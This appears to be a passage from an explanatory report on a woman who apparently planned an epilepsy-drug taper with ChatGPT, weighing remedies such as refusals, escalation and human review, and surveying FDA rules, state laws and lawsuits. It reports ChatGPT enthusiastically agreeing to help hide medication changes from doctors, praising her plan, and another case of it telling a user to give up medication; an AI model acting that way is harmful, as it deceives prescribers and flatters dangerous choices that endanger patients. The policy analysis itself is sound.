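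In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI reported that about seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. A chatbot can help most when clinics are closed, but a doctor is also less likely to correct it then. Wan sent her question about the pain in her head after 11 p.m.

### Comparing the remedies

People have proposed several ways to make chatbots safer for someone like Wan. They differ in how early they could have helped her.

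| Remedy | First chance to help Wan | Main cost to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to plan withdrawal from drugs that are dangerous to stop | January, before the taper | Less help for people whose doctor has approved a taper or made a mistake |
| Refuse to help hide medication changes from doctors | The antidepressant exchange in 2025 | Small, if the rule covers only current drugs and doses |
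| Escalate when warning symptoms appear | The first blank spell | False alarms |
| Limit long chats | Before the taper | Interruptions and lost context |
| Have people review risky chats | January, if the system flagged her request | Less privacy |
| Report deaths and serious injuries | None, though reports of earlier cases might have led to changes | Little, if reports leave out identifying details |

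**Refusing to plan a withdrawal** would have removed the timetable that Wan followed, though she might still have stopped by herself or asked another chatbot. For someone determined to stop a drug, reducing it gradually is usually safer than stopping suddenly, so a bare refusal could make matters worse. A better rule would have the model decline to write the schedule, explain why stopping is dangerous and help the user contact a doctor or pharmacist. The rule could apply only to drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as epilepsy drugs, benzodiazepines and long-term steroids. Users could still ask the model to explain a doctor's schedule.

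**Refusing to help with concealment** would probably have done more good with fewer drawbacks. According to Harrison Dupré, ChatGPT responded with an enthusiastic yes in the antidepressant exchange. A model with this rule would have refused then, and again before the appointment on 29 January. Hardly anyone benefits from misleading a prescriber about which drugs they are taking, though some patients have good reasons to keep other things from a doctor, such as a past abortion in a state that bans it. The rule couldn't have made Wan speak up, but ChatGPT would at least not have encouraged her to stay silent.

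Escalation can range from firmly telling the user to call a doctor to messaging a relative. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring one-click messages or calls to a user's emergency contacts. With such a feature, a friend might have come over after the blank spell if Wan had been willing to use it.

It is difficult to decide what should make a chatbot raise the alarm. The writer on the Mayo Clinic forum says that brain fog can resemble an absence seizure, in which a person briefly stops responding. A chatbot that raised the alarm at every report of brain fog would be useless to that writer. A combination of signs would work better, such as a possible seizure in someone who has recently reduced their dose of an epilepsy drug. Wan met that description for most of the taper.

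EMARKETER recommends that models default to "overly cautious guidance" on symptoms and dosing. But if a more cautious model wrongly told 1 per cent of its 200 million weekly health users to go to an emergency department, and a tenth of them went, there would be 200,000 needless visits a week. EMARKETER also wants disclaimers to stay visible throughout health conversations. These would be easy to add, but they might not have helped Wan, who already knew that ChatGPT wasn't a neurologist and that she had one.

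**Limits on long chats** address OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken as a chat gets longer. OpenAI began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions in August 2025, five months before the taper, so a mild version may already have failed with Wan. A stricter limit would force the user to start a new chat. That chat would not include the model's earlier praise for the plan, but it might also leave out her epilepsy and the blank spell. Stored notes could carry over the medical facts without the model's earlier opinions. People who rely on a chatbot all day, for work or because of an illness, would be inconvenienced most.

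**Human review** would have brought in somebody able to recognise the danger. OpenAI already has staff review some chats in which users appear to be planning to hurt others, but reviewing medical chats would be a much larger job. If 1 in 1,000 of the weekly health users asked about stopping a prescribed drug, that would be 200,000 people, and at five minutes each OpenAI would need about 420 full-time reviewers. If the filter used to find these chats also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would add two million chats and raise the total to about 4,600 reviewers. Reviewing only the riskiest combinations, such as an epilepsy drug and a possible seizure, would be far more manageable.

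Users would also lose some privacy. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally doesn't cover what people type into a consumer chatbot. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen warns that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks. Some users would stop asking about embarrassing or illegal matters if they thought a stranger might read the chat.

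**Incident reports** could not have saved Wan by themselves. But Eugene Torres's account of ChatGPT telling him to give up his medication appeared in June 2025, and a regulator with a file of similar reports might have pressed OpenAI to act before January. OpenAI often can't tell whether a user who stops writing has died or lost interest, so it would have to rely on families and doctors to come forward.

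Targeted escalation and refusing to help with concealment are the best of these measures, because they would have applied to the most dangerous moments in Wan's chats without affecting ordinary health questions. Both depend on the model following a rule after weeks of conversation, which GPT-4o evidently didn't do reliably, so OpenAI would also need a separate system to check the model's answers.

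### The FDA's line between wellness and medicine

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA judges intent largely from what the maker claims. In 2016 Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. It also exempted some software for doctors, provided they can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves. The exemption for doctors' software doesn't cover software for patients.

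An app sold for planning withdrawal from epilepsy drugs would therefore probably be a medical device, and its maker would need to satisfy the FDA before selling it. ChatGPT gave Wan much the same service, but OpenAI markets it as a general-purpose chatbot and tells people not to use it for diagnosis or treatment. This makes the law oddly lenient towards a product that will attempt almost any medical task, as long as its maker doesn't market it for a specific one.

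The FDA loosened its guidance on 6 January 2026, ten days before the planned start of the taper. It let more wearable devices count as wellness products and said it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provided information. A dosing plan for a particular patient is more than information in the ordinary sense, but the guidance set no specific rule for general-purpose chatbots.

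The FDA has looked more closely at mental health. In November 2025 its advisers met to discuss devices that use generative AI to treat psychiatric conditions, including what evidence companies should provide before and after the devices go on sale. The FDA had not authorised any such device at the time.

If ChatGPT were classed as a medical device, OpenAI would generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that it may have caused or contributed to a death. The classification would also slow OpenAI's frequent model updates, because significant changes to a device can need a new review. The Nelson family's side wants similar scrutiny of one part of the product, ChatGPT Health. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a demand that OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health until scientific testing and independent oversight show that it is safe. A pause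 would not have protected Wan, who appears to have used ordinary chats.

### State laws and lawsuits

States license doctors, so they have moved faster than the FDA to regulate AI that does a professional's job. Most of their laws concern therapy. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada had already prohibited AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. These laws cover mental health care in other states, so they would not have stopped a chatbot in Seattle from planning a lamotrigine taper.

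California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators could require a similar procedure for users who report dangerous symptoms while stopping a drug. California also requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these as events such as stolen models and catastrophic harm, so a single death after bad medical advice almost certainly doesn't qualify.

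State attorneys general have relied on older consumer protection laws instead. In suits filed in October 2026, eight of them also challenged a claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", according to Bernard and Hendrix. The two note that, with Florida's suit, nine state courts will be considering many of the same claims. A state that won could ask for changes that protect all its residents, including those who had not been injured. Washington, where Wan lived, isn't one of the nine.

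The federal government may resist stricter state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal state laws, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing new ones.

A bill that New York legislators considered in early 2026 comes closest to what Wan's parents want. It would make a company liable when its chatbot gives substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the company had told the user they were talking to AI. A dosing plan would clearly count as substantive advice. But the term could also cover explaining a worrying test result, and a cautious company might block such explanations along with dosing plans.

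In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a more permissive bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act. It would let AI prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system, which it had not done for GPT-4o.
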